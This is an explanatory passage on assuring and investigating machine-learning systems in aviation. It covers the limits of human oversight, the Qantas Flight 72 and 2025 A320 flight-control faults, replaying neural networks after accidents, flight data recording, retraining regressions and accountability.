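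*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the design of the tools themselves. The FAA published it for systems that its own staff use in air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. It covers tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend ways to resolve a conflict, and is written for software developers and program managers as well as human factors specialists. Involving them early makes sense because it may be too late to redesign a tool once a controller can't tell why an alert has sounded.

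An override helps only people who know when and how to use it. The autothrottle had one, but 16 of 20 pilots did not mention it in their answers. An override should therefore be a single, obvious action that leaves the aircraft stable. Pilots and controllers also need a workable fallback. A crew can abandon an approach and climb away, but a controller who switches off an assistant that has been managing 15 aircraft must first work out where they all are and what the system had planned for them.

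Limiting the system's authority is the most dependable of these remedies because it reduces the harm from errors that nobody notices. A tool that only suggests cruising altitudes cannot itself steer the airplane into a collision. However, limiting formal authority doesn't prevent over-reliance. If controllers accept 99% of a tool's suggestions without checking, those suggestions are in practice decisions, even though the tool is still classified as Level 1B.

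### When the overseer cannot see the error

A person can catch a system's error if they have independent information about the right answer and enough time and attention to compare it with the system's output. A pilot cleared to land on the left of two parallel runways knows which one to expect, and can see if the system is heading for the other. An automatic check of the runway's shape would miss this error because both runways would pass.

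Take away the independent information and the pilot is an overseer in name only. This can happen in several ways:

- The camera loses an aircraft in the sun's glare, and the pilot is looking into the same glare.
- A remote operator sees only a map drawn from the system's own estimate of the drone's position.
- The network's estimate of the runway's position is wrong, and cloud hides the runway until a few seconds before landing.
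- A controller receives a traffic forecast based on far more data than anyone could review.

The person may still be legally responsible in all these cases. SafeTeam's regulators note that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision, and that nobody has settled how to divide responsibility if a digital assistant contributed to an incident.

A safety assessment should therefore give credit for human oversight only where tests show that people catch the errors. If people catch the error in all n trials, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 36 controllers, as many as took part in MAHALO, each rejected one wrong suggestion, the result would show only that the miss rate is below about 8%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss. Even then, the tests might underestimate the miss rate in service, because people in a simulator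 expect something to go wrong and are probably more alert than they would be after months of correct advice.

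## How are accidents investigated and faults corrected?

After an accident, investigators have to work out what a system did and why, and engineers have to prevent a similar accident. If the system uses conventional logic, both groups can read it and run it on recorded data. They can also run a frozen neural network on recorded data, but they learn much less from reading it.

### The data spikes on Qantas Flight 72

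On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the airplane did not respond for about two seconds. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, many when they hit the ceiling.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to investigate. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the pitch-downs to the way the flight-control computers filtered angle-of-attack readings. The airplane had three units that supplied these readings. The computers normally averaged units 1 and 2, and compared all three to catch errors:

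- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they ignored it for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the current average of units 1 and 2 once without checking it against the middle reading.

On this flight, unit 1 was sending *spikes*, or brief false values. The timing of two spikes defeated the filter:

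| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Less than 1 second | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, the new average |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean the airplane was about to stall. Two protective functions therefore moved the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, by 4 and 6 degrees.

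Airbus tested this explanation in an engineering simulation. The recorded elevator movements alone reproduced the airplane's motion, which ruled out turbulence. The captain's recorded inputs could not have caused those elevator movements. Engineers then fed in two spikes and varied the length of the second. The simulated elevators matched the recording when the second spike continued for about 0.4 seconds after the 1.2-second period ended. Reproducing the second pitch-down took at least four spikes.

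Investigators could also find out how the flaw got into the design. Airbus had begun with the A320's filter, but a test flight in December 1991 showed that it could reject a correct sensor when the two on the other side of the airplane were temporarily wrong. Airbus fixed this problem with a redesign that introduced the 1.2-second memory. When it assessed the new design, Airbus considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

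Redundancy did not help, because the computers all used the same filter design. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and different teams had written the software for each channel, but they had worked from the same specification. The two sign-recognition networks had a similar weakness, since their data sets followed the same requirements.

### What Airbus changed and what nobody explained

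Airbus could state the dangerous condition exactly, so it could check where else it might occur. The A320 and A380 had no such memory period and would not have been significantly affected. A review of how the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, handled other flight data found some weaknesses, but no significant ones.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault. In December 2008 another Qantas A330 had the same kind of failure, and its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, before the failure could cause a pitch-down. New software removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for readings that oscillate. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

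The investigators never found out why unit 1 produced the spikes. Its processor seems to have attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, so an altitude, for example, could be sent labelled as an angle of attack. The ATSB considered a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration and radio interference, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have upset a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell. The failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit.

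The correction did not require knowing what caused the bad data, because the new filter rejects it whatever the cause. Investigators could trace how the computers responded to the spikes because the logic was readable, but they could not use that logic to explain a physical fault that left so little evidence.

### The 2025 A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, 22 people had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, cites preliminary US information that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switch from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

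Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, traced the vulnerability to one type of ELAC running software version L104. EASA ordered airlines to replace L104 with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. The aviation news service ch-aviation reported that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. On newer aircraft the change essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware. The FAA warned in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the airplane's structural strength.

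The official documents locate the fault in a particular combination of hardware and software, but do not identify the error in L104. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". A contributor to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *The SCSC Newsletter* (2026) suspects that L104 added a function without enough cross-checking between channels, but says this is a guess.

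Airlines could go back to L103+ without waiting for a full explanation. A developer could likewise reinstall an earlier version of a neural network without understanding its weights, provided that the earlier version did not have the same fault.

### Replaying a frozen network

Suppose that a runway detector guides an airplane towards a taxiway on a wet evening. Investigators could go through much the same steps as they did for Flight 72:

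1. Recover the images exactly as the network received them, after any cropping or brightening.
2. Run the same version of the network on them, with the same code and type of processor, and compare the result with the recorded output.
3. Change one feature of the images at a time, such as the reflections on the taxiway, to see what changes the output.
4. Search the training data for similar scenes.

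The second step can help locate the source of the error. If the network is deterministic and the replay matches the recording, the network produced the error from the images it received. If they differ, something may have corrupted the calculation during the flight, such as a particle striking the processor. Without a deterministic replay, investigators would find it harder to tell these causes apart.

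The third step, *counterfactual analysis*, needs more care. The first reverser neuron, max(0, 2A + B + C − 2), opens the reverser when the result is above 0.5. Suppose it did so when the landing gear carried 0.4 of its expected weight (A = 0.4) and B and C were both true, giving a result of 0.8. Reducing A to 0.2 would have kept the reverser shut, and so would making B or C false. Replay identifies these three changes that would have prevented the event, but investigators still have to find out whether any input was wrong. If all the inputs were correct, the problem is a threshold that nobody chose.

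Changing only one feature of an image is difficult. For example, removing reflections from a wet taxiway also changes its brightness and texture, and the edited image may look unlike anything a camera would record. Investigators could get better evidence by flying the same approach again in wet and dry conditions, or by rendering both in a good simulator. A saliency map may help them choose which features to test first.

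In the fourth step, investigators might find that the training data contain no images of wet taxiways at dusk. That could plausibly explain the error, but a network can handle many scenes that are missing from its training data. To test the explanation, developers could train several networks with such images and several without. If only the networks trained without them made the mistake, the missing images would look like a real cause. The test would still show only how training tends to turn out, because none of these networks is the one that flew.

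These steps can establish which images led to the error and which changes would have prevented it, but they may not show why training produced a network that treats a wet taxiway as a runway. The FAA roadmap states that no information beyond a learned system's inputs and outputs can explain its internal dynamics. Research on runway networks suggests this is slightly overstated, but nobody can yet find the reason in the weights the way Airbus found it in the filter.

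It is even harder to say where else the error will occur. Airbus could describe the condition behind the Flight 72 pitch-downs as two spikes and their timing, and then look for it in other aircraft. Investigators of the runway detector might find 200 wet scenes that cause the same error and still not know whether fresh paint on a dry taxiway would also cause it.

### What must the aircraft record?

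All of this requires a record of the inputs. Under Objective EXP-09 in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, applicants should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EXP-08 adds the results of the monitors that check the inputs, outputs and confidence. Recording should start automatically, no later than the AI system does, and continue while the system operates.

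EASA distinguishes three uses for the data:

| Use | Who uses it | What the data must help them do | Crash-protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | The operator, such as an airline | Detect unsafe use and check that remedies work | Not required |
| Continuous safety assessment | The developer, or someone acting for it | Detect unexpected behaviour or a drift in the inputs | Not required |
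| Accident investigation | Official safety investigators | Reconstruct the sequence of inputs, outputs and interactions | Yes, if the system is airborne |

For the third use, the memory must also keep its data for long periods without power, and investigators need tools to recover and decode the data. They may need voice recordings or images of the workstation to find where communication between the user and the system failed.

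Flight 72 shows why the first two uses matter as well. The same unit had failed in the same way in 2006, without affecting the flight controls. Maintenance staff tested it, found nothing wrong and returned it to service. The ATSB considered that reasonable at the time, but noted that airlines' records often did not link a fault to an individual unit, so a pattern could go unnoticed for years. For a learned system, the record should also include the version of the network, so that investigators know which one to replay.

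Cameras produce far more data than most sensors. For example, a colour camera that takes ten images a second, each with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and three bytes per pixel, produces about 6.2 megabytes per image. The table compares this with smaller records of the same scene.

| What the aircraft records | Data per second | Data per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full images, uncompressed | 62 MB | 224 GB |
| Images reduced to 224 by 224 pixels for the network | 1.5 MB | 5.4 GB |
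| Compressed video at 5 megabits a second | 0.6 MB | 2.3 GB |
| Four runway corners with uncertainties | 0.6 kB | 2.3 MB |

The data in the last row show the network's output but are not enough to rerun the network. Compressed video lets a person see the wet taxiway, but compression alters the pixels, so the network's output might differ in a replay. The reduced images allow an exact replay but may be too coarse for an investigator to see what in the scene caused the network's error. A sensible design would store both the reduced images and the video, at under 8 gigabytes an hour for one camera. It could also keep full images for the last three minutes, which would take about 11 gigabytes.

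Operators and developers need less detail over a much longer period. They could keep the outputs and the monitors' results from every flight, and save images only when a monitor raises an alert. A developer looking for drift would also need a random sample of images that raised no alert, because a monitor may not detect a gradual change.

### Correcting code and retraining a network

When engineers change conventional code, they can see which lines differ and trace which requirements and tests those lines affect. They then run *regression tests* to check that everything else still works. This process limits what they have to review, but they can still miss mistakes. Engineers introduced the flaw behind Flight 72 while correcting another fault. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not generally have looked closely at such a change during development.

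The effects of retraining are much harder to limit, because the same weights contribute to many outputs. Suppose engineers find that the first neuron opens the reverser too readily when only wheel speed confirms a landing. They retrain it and get the second neuron from the earlier comparison. It requires more load on the landing gear in that case, as they intended. But it requires less when wheel speed and radio altitude both confirm a landing, so the reverser now opens more easily in a case they didn't mean to change. All eight on-off tests still pass.

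Real networks can change in the same way. The earlier measurements of repeated training showed that a retrained network can score almost the same overall but do far worse on one class of images.

An overall score can hide a *regression*, meaning a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old network makes 200 errors on a test of 10,000 images and the new one makes 100, the new network might have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected 180 and introduced 80. Engineers need to compare the two versions image by image to find out which happened, and then examine any new errors. If the 80 new errors were all on images of wet taxiways, that might be a good reason to reject the new network even though it makes fewer errors overall.

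The FAA accepts that repeating safety assurance for each new version will limit how often developers can update a learned system. The agency wants future methods to specify sufficient and proportionate checks for a revision, but its roadmap does not define them. A cautious developer would repeat every test, redo any proofs about the old weights for the new ones, and add the accident images to a regression set. Those images cannot count as independent evidence if the developer trained the new version on them.

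The quickest safe correction often does not change the network's weights. An operator can stop using the detector on wet evenings, much as Airbus first addressed the A330 fault with a crew procedure. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the detected runway with a map. A reviewer can trace either measure to a requirement, but it helps only in the conditions investigators have identified.

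### Who is accountable?

An official safety investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, and the ATSB does not assign blame or determine liability. It can still identify weaknesses in a company's work, and it found that Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes from a single unit in its development process.

Responsibility for avionics was already divided before neural networks. After the A320 recall, Thales, which makes the ELAC, said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, as Hepher (2025) reported in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*. Three passengers have nevertheless sued Thales, Airbus and JetBlue, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They allege JetBlue knew of problems with the computers, and their lawyers point out that French experts attributed the event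 to a switch between ELACs rather than solar radiation.

With a learned system, investigators would also have to consider the people who collected and labelled the data and those who trained the network. Version records can show who supplied an image or approved a model. If the data requirements included wet taxiways but the dataset had no images of them, investigators can identify that omission as clearly as the ATSB identified the one in Airbus's analysis. If the dataset did include those images and the network still failed, investigators may not find a specific mistake by anyone.

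Under the FAA's principles, the designer and maintainer of an AI system are accountable for it, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else. That seems right even when nobody can explain the error, because the designer chose a component whose errors nobody could list in advance and argued that the remaining risk was acceptable. An operator may share responsibility if it used the system outside its approved conditions or ignored warnings in its own data. Blaming a pilot for missing an error would be much harder to justify if neither the training nor the display provided a way to recognise it.
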